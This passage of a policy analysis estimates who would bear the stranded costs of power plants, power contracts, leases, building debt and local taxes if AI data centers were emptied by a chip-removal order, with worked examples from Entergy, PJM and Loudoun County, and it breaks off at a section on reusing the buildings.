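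A second E3 paper, *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the case of a departing load. It models a case in which Dominion builds power plants and transmission for a 100 MW data center in Virginia, but the load never arrives. The net cost to other customers is $415 million under the previous tariff and $57 million under GS-5. The paper estimates that the GS-5 loss would add $0.000042 per kilowatt-hour to average rates, or about 50 cents a year for a household that uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours. The data-center company CloudHQ funded the work.

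The $57 million may be too low because Bertolacini and colleagues count the customer's collateral in addition to its exit fee. Collateral normally secures a debt and does not add to it. Full collateral for 100 MW would be $150 million, or $45 million with the largest credit reduction. Without counting the collateral as extra revenue, the net cost would be roughly $100–210 million, still far less than under the previous tariff.

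Neither E3 paper estimates what would happen if many sites emptied together. The first mainly covers years when load was stable or growing. The second follows one site and assumes its operator pays the exit fee. It treats the complete loss of a site as very unlikely, partly because another large user could take over the capacity or the utility could sell it in PJM's market. Either would be much harder after a mass closure.

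Data centers could pay their full share for years and still leave other customers with a large bill. Suppose the hypothetical system cost $1.5 billion a year and had a peak of 15,000 MW before the data centers arrived, so customers paid $100 a year per kW of peak demand. The data centers added 5,000 MW and $500 million a year, which kept the rate at $100. A study of those years would correctly find no subsidy. If the data centers left and the grid still cost $2 billion a year, the original customers would pay $133.33 per kW, a third more than before the data centers came.

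## Power plants and power purchase agreements

Someone also has to pay for the power plants after the chips are gone. Unlike a power line that ends at an emptied site, a plant can usually serve other customers, so the loss depends on what its electricity is worth to them and on who agreed to pay for the plant. Apart from ordinary utility service with its minimum generation charges, data centers get their power under four main arrangements.

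| Arrangement | Example | Remaining cost | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility builds a plant for one customer | Entergy's gas plants for Meta | Construction cost not yet recovered | The customer until its contract ends, then ratepayers |
| Contract for delivery of power | Microsoft's nuclear contract with Constellation | The fixed price of the power, minus resale income | The data-center company |
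| Contract settled against the market price | Equinix's wind contracts | The gap between the fixed and market prices | The data-center company |
| Generators on the site | Amazon's planned gas plant in West Texas | Debt on the plant, or payments to its owner | The plant's owner, or the company that promised to pay it |

### Gas plants for a single customer

In August 2025, Louisiana regulators approved three 754 MW gas plants that the utility Entergy would build to serve Meta's Hyperion campus (S&P Global, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*, 2025). The project costs $3.2 billion, and Meta covers most of it under a 15-year contract (Energy Central, *Louisiana PSC Approves 3 Controversial Gas Plants Ahead of Schedule*). The contract lasts roughly half the average life of a gas turbine, according to News From The States.

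If Meta pays at the normal rate of depreciation over 30 years, $1.6 billion will be left unpaid at the end of the contract, but if it pays the full cost within 15 years, nothing will be. BIZ Magazine reported that Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, described something close to the second case to regulators. Hand said that if Meta doesn't renew, Entergy will have "a gift paid for by Meta", plants that can replace those that are aging in 2041. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) includes material under seal. The Lens reported that one regulator, Commissioner Lewis, still questioned the need for three plants for one customer.

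If the chips were removed after year 4, Entergy would still have about $2.8 billion to recover at the normal rate. Meta's payments over the remaining 11 years would reduce that to $1.6 billion if the contract stayed in force. According to News From The States, Entergy says it can change the contract without the regulators' permission, though it must notify them.

Three spare gas plants could be useful to a utility with an old fleet. Entergy now plans ten, for a campus expected to draw about four times the peak demand of New Orleans. IEEFA, a research group critical of the gas expansion, warns in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that ratepayers would be liable for stranded costs if demand fell short. If all ten plants are the same size, they total 7.5 GW, and Entergy seems unlikely to need that much replacement capacity at once.

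One of the plants is over its original budget (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*). In a proposed settlement filed on December 4, 2026, Meta agreed to cover another $331 million in costs, including $238 million toward construction of Entergy's Westlake plant (Mckendry, 2026, *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*). The money Meta contributes to construction can't become a stranded cost for ratepayers, whatever happens to the chips later.

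*In the Dark* (Glaser Schoff, Havumaki and Whited, 2026), a paper on Mississippi written for environmental groups, recommends that for costs customers don't pay up front, contracts have a term tied to the life of the equipment and an exit fee equal to the present value of the unrecovered costs. Both are needed because an exit fee recovers costs from a customer that leaves in year 4, but not from one that stays for 15 years and then declines to renew. In Mississippi, Entergy is building three more gas plants of about 750 MW each, and its contracts with data centers are confidential.

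### Buying a plant's output

A PPA can last longer than Entergy's contract with Meta. In September 2024, Constellation announced that Microsoft would buy energy for 20 years from a reactor that Constellation planned to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor can produce about 835 MW. If it runs at full power 90% of the time, it will generate 6.6 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year.

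The companies did not announce a price. But if Microsoft had no use for the power after year 4, every $10 per megawatt-hour by which the contract price exceeded the market price would cost it $66 million a year. Over the remaining 16 years, the present value of that cost would be about $620 million at a 7% discount rate.

Consolidation might not cause this loss, because the company holds the PPA and can keep it after a building empties. If the chips move to another site on the same regional grid, the company can use the power there. PPAs become a problem mainly when the chips are switched off, destroyed or moved to another region.

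A contract settled against the market price is even less tied to a building. Equinix signed such contracts in 2015 for about 225 MW of wind power in Texas and Oklahoma. While a data center is running, such a contract steadies its power costs. Suppose a company uses 1 million MWh a year and has a contract for the same amount at $70 per MWh. Its total cost is $70 million whether the market price is $50 or $90. At $50, it spends $50 million on power and pays the wind farm $20 million. At $90, it spends $90 million on power and receives $20 million from the wind farm.

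After the chips are turned off, the company no longer has a power bill but is still bound by the contract. It pays $20 million a year when power is cheap and receives $20 million a year when power is expensive. The company signed the contract to reduce its risk, but with no power bill to offset these payments, it now gains when electricity prices are high and loses when they are low.

### Leaving a contract early

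A buyer with unwanted power can resell it, assign the contract to another company, or end the contract and pay the seller damages. The cost of each depends mostly on the same calculation:

*loss = Σₜ (contract price − expected market price in year t) × yearly volume ÷ (1 + discount rate)ᵗ*

The sum covers every remaining year. For example, a contract might cover 1 million MWh a year at $70 per MWh, with ten years left. That volume is an average of 114 MW, roughly half of what the example site would use. If the market price stays $20 below the contract price, the gap costs $20 million a year. At a 7% discount rate, the ten discount factors add up to 7.02, so the present value of that cost is about $140 million.

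| Market price per MWh | Result each year | Present value over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $10 million gain | $70 million gain |
| $70 | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | $20 million loss | $140 million loss |
| $40 | $30 million loss | $211 million loss |

The gain in the first row is realistic. Energy in PJM averaged $72.68 per MWh in the first half of 2026, up from $49.21 a year earlier, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. At that price, the owner of a contract at $70 per MWh could resell the power at a small profit, and a government would have no reason to compensate it for the contract.

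A buyer that resells the power still bears the risk that prices will fall. If it expects $50 and the price falls to $40, it loses another $70 million. It also has to find a trader to sell the power or a customer willing to sign a multi-year contract.

Assigning a contract moves the risk to somebody else but doesn't remove the loss. A company that can buy power for $50 will not take over a $70 contract unless the old buyer pays it about $140 million. The seller will usually also want to approve the new buyer's credit. A utility might want the contract, particularly if the power is available at all hours. Power Magazine's *Google, I&M Strike Landmark Deal to Share Clean Capacity* describes Google's contract with Indiana Michigan Power, which includes an arrangement to share clean capacity.

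Termination damages settle the whole contract in one payment. A typical formula pays the seller what it loses by selling at market prices, plus its costs of replacing the contract. The two sides have to agree on ten years of future prices, and each $1 difference in the assumed price changes the damages by $7 million. Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 4% raises the $140 million to $162 million.

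An order to remove AI chips would not necessarily excuse the buyer from its power contract. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of US utilities, publishes a standard contract for power sales. Its force majeure clause excuses a party from performing after events beyond its control, but does not cover a buyer's inability to use or resell the power economically. A company whose chips have been removed could still take delivery and resell the power at a loss, so it would probably have to. Long-term power purchase agreements often have their own wording, and some may treat a change in law differently.

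### Why power prices would fall

If many data centers closed, the price of electricity would fall, and each company would lose more on its power contracts than if it had closed alone, because a single closure barely moves the price. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) provides a simple model of this. The price settles where demand equals supply, and ordinary customers cut their use faster than data centers do as the price rises. With figures based on Texas, the model starts with 63 GW of supply, 55 GW of ordinary demand, 8 GW of data-center demand and a price of $30 per MWh.

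Crosier and colleagues use the model to study growth, but it can also estimate what happens when data centers leave. If supply stays fixed and one 250 MW site leaves, the price falls by about 17 cents per MWh. If all 8 GW leaves, the price has to fall to $24.18 per MWh before other customers use all the spare power. For a contract of 1 million MWh a year with ten years left, losing the single site adds about $1.2 million to the loss, and losing all 8 GW adds $41 million. These figures are rough because the model leaves out transmission limits and plant closures.

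Capacity prices, which PJM pays plants for being available, could fall much further. The price rose from $28.92 per MW per day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Reserves exceeded their target by 2.7 percentage points in the first auction and 0.7 points in the second. Between the two auctions, PJM also changed how it rates plants' reliability, so the smaller surplus doesn't explain the whole increase.

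For 2028–29, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than it needed, and the price reached the cap of $325. Its forecast included 21,470 MW of data-center load, as Monitoring Analytics reported. PJM needs about 0.94 MW of rated capacity for each MW of forecast peak, so the effect of removing data centers can be estimated:

*to end the shortage: 6,831 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 7,300 MW of load*

*if all data-center load left: 21,470 × 0.94 − 6,831 ≈ 13,400 MW of surplus*

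The first 30 or so departures of sites like the example would therefore only fill the gap, and the price might stay near the cap. After that, the price could drop quickly. A price floor of $175 would limit the fall for a while, but the cap and floor cover only four auctions, the third of which was in July 2026, according to PJM (2026).

Suppose the 1 million MWh contract also gives the buyer 120 MW of capacity to sell. That capacity is worth $14.2 million a year at $325 per MW-day, but only $1.3 million at $28.92. A fall from the higher price to the lower would cost the buyer about $13 million a year, as much as a $13 per MWh fall in the energy price.

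Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in capacity charges for 2028–29 to data centers, and $29.4 billion over the last four auctions. Much of this is due to sites that don't exist yet. For the previous auction, Monitoring Analytics found that forecasts of future data centers had raised prices by 61%, while existing and committed ones had raised them by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). Emptying only the sites already running might therefore lower capacity prices very little, while an agreement that also ended most plans for new AI sites would lower them far more.

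Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that PJM's auction design and modeling are the main reason for higher bills, and estimate that modeling errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If PJM corrected such errors before the data centers left, their departure would lower prices by less.

### Capacity that AEP's utilities could not sell

A buyer can't always resell surplus capacity, even in a tight market. Four utilities owned by American Electric Power (AEP) supply their own capacity instead of buying it in PJM's auctions. PJM's rules cap the surplus they may sell in those auctions at 1,300 MW. They had already sold 1,237 MW for 2026–27, according to PJM (2025), and in November 2025 they asked FERC to let them sell up to 750 MW more.

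PJM's market monitor and a group of independent power producers objected that the utilities [appeared] to be offloading capacity they had acquired for data centers that never materialized, Howland reported. The monitor mainly argued that the utilities could sell this capacity cheaply and unfairly undercut companies that risk their own money, because the utilities' customers guarantee its cost. AEP argued that the sale would lower capacity prices and reduce fuel charges for its customers. PJM supported the request because its main auction had secured only 139 MW more than required.

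FERC refused in February 2026. By then PJM had lowered its demand forecast, and its surplus was 2,630 MW larger than after the main auction. FERC said AEP's surplus resulted from "its own business decisions", according to Howland. At the main auction's price of $329.17 per MW per day, 750 MW would have earned about $90 million for the year, although the price in the later auction might have been lower.

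After a removal order, a utility could reasonably argue that the government caused its surplus. But the objection that resale undercuts other sellers would remain, and would be stronger if dozens of utilities wanted to sell at once. The domestic law implementing an agreement could waive resale caps in advance, which would help the utilities' customers at the expense of independent plant owners.

The risk exists even without a treaty. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that an estimated 191 GW of planned data-center capacity faces new risk after the November 2026 elections. PJM has proposed a special auction to cover a capacity shortfall, and says the auction's success depends on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

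Under an earlier proposal, Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026), individual data centers would seek capacity for 15 years in such an auction. If the example site had committed to 250 MW at $325 per megawatt-day, it would owe about $326 million for the 11 years after its chips were removed. The operator would bear that loss first, instead of the utility's other customers.

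### Generators on the site

Some data centers generate their own power instead of relying on a utility. Latitude Media's *What happens when the biggest customer on the grid can walk away?* cites a February 2026 analysis that found 56 GW of such generation under development, about 75% of it gas. Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW off-grid site in West Texas, and Microsoft is developing one of about 2 GW nearby with Chevron. Pomerantz (2026) describes both in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* but cautions that many such projects are speculative.

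An off-grid plant protects ratepayers, because no utility has spent money on it. But without a grid connection, its owner can't sell the power to anyone else once the chips are gone. A new connection would need its own study and perhaps a long line, and the owner would then be selling into a market where prices were already falling. If another company owns the plant, the data-center operator may owe that company fixed payments for years.

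The owner could sell the machines. New gas turbines take five to seven years to arrive, according to Crosier and colleagues, so used ones should be valuable today. Small turbines on trailers are easy to move, but a large combined-cycle plant, which uses the heat from its gas turbines to drive a steam turbine, is much harder to take apart and reuse.

Suppose an off-grid version of the example site had 300 MW of generators, including spares. Entergy's Mississippi plants cost about $1,600 per kW, so this plant would cost about $480 million new. If half of that paid for turbines and generators, and these sold for 25–70% of their original cost, as assumed earlier for backup generators, the owner would get $60–168 million. The lower figure is again more likely after a general order.

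Inspectors would also have more work at these sites because they could not use utility meter readings to detect that chips had returned. They would need their own meters on the generators and perhaps on the gas supply.

### Customers who would gain

Lower power prices hurt a company with an unwanted PPA but help almost everyone who buys electricity. When the market price in the earlier example falls from $50 to $40, the company loses another $70 million, but whoever buys its power saves the same amount. For the country as a whole, this $70 million is a transfer, and the waste comes from building plants that nobody needed.

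Howland reported that data-center load added $10.48 per MWh, or 9%, to PJM's wholesale power cost in the first seven months of 2026 through capacity charges alone. Avoiding that cost would save a household that uses 12 MWh a year about $126 a year if its supplier passed on the full amount.

Customers would have to wait for some of this, because PJM has already set its main capacity prices through May 2029. Consumer advocates and the market monitor want PJM to delay the next auction, planned for December 2026, until it removes data centers from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, 2026). Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, has said the price impacts so far "are not reversible", according to Climate Power's *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* (2026).

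Customers of a utility that owns its power plants may gain much less. Entergy's customers in Louisiana pay for its plants, so a lower market price doesn't automatically reduce their bills. They benefit only if the spare plants save fuel, earn money from outside sales or replace something Entergy would otherwise have to build.

Spare capacity could also let old plants close. Energy Central's *PJM's latest capacity auction* reports that owners of 17 generating units in PJM, totaling about 1,100 MW, had withdrawn plans to retire them by the July 2025 auction. Without the data centers, some of these units might no longer earn enough to stay open. Newer gas plants could replace them, usually burning less fuel and polluting less, but any unpaid cost of the old plants would become another stranded cost.

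Each closure would also push prices back up and reduce the losses on PPAs. If the market price were $40 for three years and $50 for the next seven, the loss on the $70 contract would be about $167 million instead of $211 million. A government that compensated buyers immediately, using the low prices just after the order, would probably pay too much. It could instead make yearly payments based on actual prices, but it would then need to ensure that buyers still tried to resell their power at the best price.

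## Leases, building debt and local taxes

The example site's operator owns its building, so it bears any loss in the building's value. Many AI companies rent instead, in which case the loss can fall on the landlord, the landlord's lenders or, through a guarantee, the tenant.

County land records are the first place to check for who bears the loss on a stranded building. The deed names the owner, often a company that exists only to hold one site, and a recorded mortgage names the lender. The lease is usually private, but a publicly traded tenant's quarterly and annual reports disclose its total lease commitments and its larger guarantees.

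### Three ways to own a data center

An AI company may build the site with its own cash or with bonds that it must repay whatever happens to the building. The bondholders have a claim on the whole company, so one empty building matters little to them.

A developer may instead build the site and lease it out for 10 to 20 years. Bisnow reports that leases to the largest cloud companies typically run at least 10 years. The developer borrows against the rent, and its lenders care mostly about the tenant's credit.

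In the newest arrangement, a special-purpose company owns the building and the tenant signs a short, renewable lease. Lenders would not normally finance a building for decades on a few years of rent, so the tenant also provides a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up a shortfall if it leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount.

### Meta's guarantee at Hyperion

A joint venture between Meta and Blue Owl owns the Hyperion campus. The buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). Meta will lease the whole campus for four years once construction is complete, with options to extend. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operations, it may owe the venture a capped payment based on what the campus is then worth.

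Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee was decisive for lenders, who competed to provide $26 billion of debt. The structure also keeps that debt off Meta's books. Meta's announcement gives no dollar figure for the guarantee's cap and no exclusions beyond "certain conditions". If an emptied Hyperion were worth a third of its cost, or $9 billion, the debt could exceed its value by as much as $17 billion.

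Meta (2026) gave more detail about a similar venture with BlackRock, for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. The lease there also lasts four years, and four options to extend could stretch it to 20. The guarantee has a threshold of about $13 billion, which falls over time. If Meta has to pay within the first 16 years, the most it can owe is:

*threshold − fair value of the property at that time*

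The campus will cost about $14 billion, with $12.5 billion of debt. The threshold therefore starts slightly above the debt, and lenders should be safe as long as Meta can pay and the threshold falls no faster than the debt.

Whether Meta would have to pay after a removal order depends on the guarantee's unpublished conditions, which might, for example, exclude losses that a government causes. It depends just as much on the definition of fair value, because an appraiser who assumed that the next tenant could install AI chips might find no shortfall.

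Meta's commitments under ordinary leases are also growing. At the end of March 2026 it had committed to $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly report. BTW Media reports that the figure reached $278.99 billion by the end of June, and that in July Meta signed about $68 billion more in leases with terms of 18 to 20 years. These totals understate its exposure to short leases with guarantees, because accounting rules count rent from an optional renewal only if the tenant is reasonably certain to renew. Many of the buildings are presumably unfinished, so an order could come before Meta starts paying rent.

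### When the chips leave and when the tenant fails

Suppose a developer owns the example site's land, building and plant, which cost $2.4 billion, and leases them to the operator for 15 years at $216 million a year. The developer borrowed $1.8 billion at 6% and repays it over 20 years in equal yearly payments of $157 million. After year 4 it still owes $1.59 billion.

If the chips are removed and the lease continues, the tenant owes about $2.4 billion over the remaining 11 years. At a 7% discount rate, the present value is $1.62 billion, roughly five times the cost of keeping the site's GS-5 power contract. The developer can use the rent to keep paying its lenders. The lenders' risk comes when the lease ends, because the developer will still owe $661 million and may have no tenant.

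The tenant might argue that the order defeated the purpose of the lease. US courts rarely accept this if the premises still have some other use. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), the California Supreme Court held a car dealer to its lease even though the wartime government had restricted sales of new cars. The landlord and tenant can agree to a different rule in the lease.

If the tenant fails, the rent stops. US bankruptcy law limits a landlord's claim for future rent to the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years. Here the limit is about $356 million, and the landlord and the tenant's other unsecured creditors must share whatever money is left. If the site sells for $800 million, as assumed earlier, the lenders are still owed about $790 million after the sale.

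Under terms like El Paso's, the example site would have started with about $2.1 billion of debt and a guarantee threshold of $2.2 billion. The table uses assumed values for the end of year 4, with debt down to $1.9 billion and the threshold down to $2.0 billion. Lenders' losses are shown before any recovery from the bankrupt tenant.

| Who owns the building | Chips leave, AI company stays solvent | AI company fails |
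|---|---|---|
| The AI company | The company bears the loss in value | Its creditors share the proceeds of a sale |
| A developer, with a 15-year lease | The tenant owes $216 million a year for 11 years | The developer loses its stake and the lenders up to $790 million |
| A special-purpose company, with a four-year lease and a guarantee | The tenant can leave, but may owe up to $1.2 billion | The owners lose their stake and the lenders up to $1.1 billion |

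A tenant that expected AI chips to return might prefer to renew the short lease. Four more years at the same rent would cost $732 million in present value. If the threshold fell to $1.6 billion by year 8 and the site was still worth $800 million, leaving then would cost another $610 million in present value. Renewing and then leaving in year 8 would therefore cost about $140 million more than leaving at once, which may be a fair price for keeping the site for those four years.

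A residual value guarantee, like the corporate guarantees behind power contracts, would be weakest after a general order. If the El Paso campus lost two-thirds of its value before the threshold declined, Meta could owe about $8.3 billion for it alone, and other guarantees might come due within the same few years.

### Loudoun County and the tax on servers

Some local governments tax computing equipment every year, so they can lose more tax revenue from the removal of the chips than from the fall in the building's value. Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 200 data centers and relies heavily on this tax. City Journal gives figures from the county's proposed budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in July 2026.

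| Source of county tax revenue | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment in data centers | $879 million | 31% |
| Data-center real estate | $417 million | 14% |
| Everything else | About $1.6 billion | 55% |

Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a civic group's summary of the adopted budget, also puts the data centers' share at 45%. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) puts it at almost 40%. The lower figure may be older or based on a different total, since the county administrator gave 38% of general-fund revenue for the previous year, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*.

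A consolidation would remove only part of the $879 million, because the county also taxes ordinary cloud servers. If AI servers made up a quarter of the taxable value, the county would lose about $220 million a year, or 8% of its tax revenue. It would save little on services, since only about 4 cents of each dollar from data centers goes to services for them, according to City Journal.

Other counties depend less on equipment. In neighboring Prince William County, taxes on computer equipment made up $123.9 million (42%) of the $293.7 million that data centers paid for tax year 2024, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025).

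Equipment tax falls quickly as servers age. Under the schedule that DMA, a tax adviser, published for 2026, Loudoun taxes data-center computers on 60% of their original cost in the first year, then 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, and 5% after that. The rate is $4.15 per $100, as Blue Ridge Leader reported. If the example site were in Loudoun and had bought all $5.2 billion of its computing equipment at once, it would owe:

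| Year | Taxable share of original cost | Equipment tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $129 million |
| 2 | 45% | $97 million |
| 3 | 30% | $65 million |
| 4 | 15% | $32 million |
| 5 | 10% | $22 million |

When the chips are removed after year 4, the county at first loses $22 million a year in tax. It loses more later because it can't tax the servers that would have replaced them. If the operator had spent another $5.2 billion on servers every five years, the tax would have averaged $69 million a year.

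The building tax would also fall, because it is based on assessed value. At Loudoun's rate of $0.805 per $100, a drop in that value from $2.4 billion to $800 million would cut the yearly bill from $19 million to $6 million.

Loudoun's reserve for bad years, the Revenue Stabilization Fund, is small. Its target is 10% of yearly data-center property taxes, or about $130 million, less than eight weeks of revenue from the equipment tax. Robert Wertz, the county's chief tax assessor, told Marketplace that the fund is for "blips in the budget" caused by wrong estimates.

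Loudoun County has recovered from a technology bust before. After the dot-com crash, it had vacant buildings and a tax base that was 81% residential, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia*. The base is now 51% commercial, but the recovery took many years and came from data centers, the industry that an agreement would restrict.

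### Tax breaks and public borrowing

States and counties often attract data centers with tax abatements, which reduce or waive a tax for a set period. Virginia exempts qualifying companies from sales tax on servers. At a 6% rate, this would save the example site $312 million on its first set of equipment. The state gives up the money when the company buys the servers, so it has nothing left to withhold when the company removes them. State auditors found that the exemption returned 22 cents in state revenue for each dollar, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026).

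That figure leaves out county property taxes, the main public benefit in places like Loudoun. City Journal, published by a free-market think tank, also defends the exemption by arguing that sales taxes should fall on consumers, not on purchases between businesses. Opponents reply that the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). The two sides disagree partly about whose budget to count, since the state forgoes most of the money and a few counties collect the property taxes.

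Virginia kept the exemption in 2026 but added the first statewide US tax on data centers' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Howard gives the rate as $0.011 per kilowatt-hour in *Virginia Should Not Balance Its Budget on One Industry*. At that rate, the example site would pay $22 million a year if it used 2 million MWh while running, and less than $200,000 a year while idle.

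Counties and towns may also borrow to build roads and water mains for a new site. If general taxes back the bonds, all taxpayers share the remaining payments after the chips are removed. A special district can limit the payments to a smaller group. Loudoun and neighboring Fairfax County created one in 1987 to improve Route 28, and commercial and industrial landowners there pay a small extra property tax. Such a tax continues after the servers are removed, though it brings in less if the buildings lose value.

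Some towns spend equipment tax revenue directly on public works. *Leesburg Town Council Adopts Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* lists $2.96 million from this tax, about half of it for paving. Losing this revenue would delay repairs but leave no debt behind.

### Which protections would work

A repayment clause requires a company to return past tax breaks if it leaves early. If Loudoun had waived half of the example site's equipment tax, the company would have saved $162 million over four years. A clause covering the whole period could recover all of it, but one covering only the last two years would recover $49 million. The clause should mention government-ordered removal, because the company will otherwise argue that it did not choose to leave. The company may still add the repayment to any claim for public compensation.

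A decommissioning bond pays to clear a site if the owner abandons it. Counties often require one for solar and wind farms. A bond would spare a county the cost of clearing a derelict data center, but it wouldn't replace lost tax. If its terms treated two idle years as abandonment, they could force an owner to demolish a sealed site just before AI chips were allowed back. An owner that maintains the site and renews the bond should be able to wait.

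Payments in place of taxes are probably the most useful protection if they include a fixed minimum. The company pays the county a negotiated yearly sum instead of property tax. If that sum depends on the equipment installed, it disappears when the chips are removed. Suppose a county borrows $60 million at 4% over 20 years for the example site's roads and water. A minimum payment of $4.4 million a year for 20 years would cover the debt, and would be small for a company paying $216 million in rent. A minimum that replaced the average equipment tax of $69 million would be much harder to negotiate.

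At a leased data center, the tenant usually owns the servers and the landlord owns the building, so a county should get the tenant's signature on any promise about equipment. Because the landlord may have no assets besides the building, the county should also get a letter of credit to back the larger payments.

Loudoun is also reducing its need to borrow. Its latest six-year construction plan uses $347 million more local tax money but only $64 million more debt than the plan from two years earlier, according to Loudoun Coalition. If revenue from the equipment tax fell, the county could postpone projects it had planned to pay for in cash, but it would still have to repay its bonds.

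## Other uses for the building and its cooling plant

A new tenant could restore some of the rent, property tax and power payments lost when a site empties. Most prospective tenants would bring ordinary servers or none, so the owner has to work out how much of a building designed for AI chips such tenants could use.

### Checking whether a use fits

The last column of the table assumes that the example site held Nvidia GB300 NVL72 racks, each a cabinet with 72 AI chips. Lenovo, which sells these racks, rates each at 135 kW, with peaks up to 155 kW. The site's 200 MW would power about 1,500 of them.

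| Check | Question for the owner | Example site |
|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | How much do the tenant's racks draw, and how many fit? | About 1,500 racks of 135 kW |
| Cooling method | Does the equipment need cold air or liquid? | Mostly liquid |
| Floor load | Can the floor carry the equipment? | Built for racks of more than a ton |
| Network delay | How far away are the users and the tenant's other servers? | Depends on the location |
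| Backup power | How long an outage can the tenant tolerate? | Possibly less backup than a cloud site |
| Conversion cost | Is converting cheaper than building new? | A new cloud site costs about $10 million per MW |
| Size of demand | How many emptied sites could such tenants fill? | 200 MW to fill at each |

A floor built for AI racks can usually hold ordinary servers. By Lenovo's figures, the trays in one GB300 rack weigh 675 kg, not counting the frame, power supplies and pipes, and most ordinary racks are lighter. A rack packed with hard disks can be about as heavy as an AI rack, so a storage company should still check the floor's load limit.

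Network delay can rule out a remote site for some uses. A signal takes about 1 millisecond to travel 100 km through fiber and back, so a site 1,000 km from its users adds about 10 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for backups, but it is too long for many databases that wait for a second site to confirm each change.

### From liquid cooling back to air

Direct-to-chip cooling removes heat through metal cold plates that sit on the processors. A pump circulates coolant between the plates and a coolant distribution unit. In Nvidia's design, the coolant is three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol. According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the coolant can enter at 45°C and leave at about 55°C. At these temperatures, large outdoor radiators called dry coolers can release the heat for most of the year without chillers.

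Fans in ordinary servers pull in air that is usually below about 27°C, and water at 45°C can't cool air to that temperature. To run these servers, the operator may have to add chillers, air handlers, barriers between the cold and hot aisles, and power outlets for many more racks. Cooling towers would also need a water supply. At NVIDIA's figure of 2.6 million gallons per MW a year, 100 MW of servers would use 260 million gallons a year, and the site may have permits for almost none.

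The new cooling would cost roughly $2.2 million per MW, based on Turner & Townsend's cost data for the mechanical plant of an air-cooled site in Columbus. For 100 MW, that is $216 million, close to the $200 million assumed earlier for converting half of the example site. Reusing pipes and chillers would lower the cost, while rewiring the halls would raise it.

Backup power could add to the cost. Turner & Townsend points out that some AI sites can manage with less of it than cloud sites, whose customers expect uninterrupted service. In a survey for Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), at least 96% of operators had some spare power equipment. However, an air-cooled site needs less backup for its cooling. Servers with cold plates typically tolerate only a few seconds without circulation, whereas ordinary racks below 10 kW can last several minutes, according to Uptime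 Institute's *Lower density brings server efficiency and cooling gains* (2026).

Many AI halls already have some air cooling. In a GB300 rack, liquid cools the processors and air cools parts such as storage drives and network modules. Lenovo's product guide puts the air-cooled share at about 10%, while its interactive model of the rack gives 18 kW, or 13%. The example site could therefore remove 20–27 MW of heat by air.

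Newer sites will be harder to convert. Nvidia's Rubin generation cools every component with liquid and has no fans, so a hall built only for Rubin may have almost no air cooling to reuse.

### Floor space may run out before power

Ordinary racks use far less power than AI racks. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators for the most common power per rack at their sites. The answers averaged just over 11 kW, or 7.8 kW excluding a few high-density sites.

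| Equipment | Power per rack | 1,500 racks would draw |
|---|---|---|
| Most common ordinary rack | 4–5 kW | 6–7.5 MW |
| Average without high-density sites | 7.8 kW | 12 MW |
| Dense air-cooled rack | 20–25 kW | 30–38 MW |
| GB300 NVL72 | 135 kW | 203 MW |

Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density* reports that a survey by AFCOM, an association of data-center managers, found a much higher average of 27 kW per rack. Part of the gap may come from AI racks, which raise an average quickly. Even at 27 kW each, 1,500 racks would draw only about 40 MW.

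The example site could therefore take 1,500 average racks with little new cooling, but those racks would use only 6% of its server power. A tenant that wanted 100 MW would need about 12,800 racks at 7.8 kW each, or 5,000 at 20 kW. If the halls have room for only 1,500 racks, the earlier estimate that a cloud company might pay $800 million for the site is far too high.

Some AI buildings have much more room. Meta's AI data center in Temple, Texas, has about as much computing capacity as the example site. Its Building A covers 701,631 square feet, according to a filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Epoch AI's *Meta Temple* estimates that the first two buildings there have 152 MW of IT power. If Building A provides half of that, about 9,700 average racks would use the same power. At 30 square feet each, including aisles, they would fill less than half of the floor. An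 owner should therefore record the floor area of the halls as well as their power.

### Ordinary servers and storage

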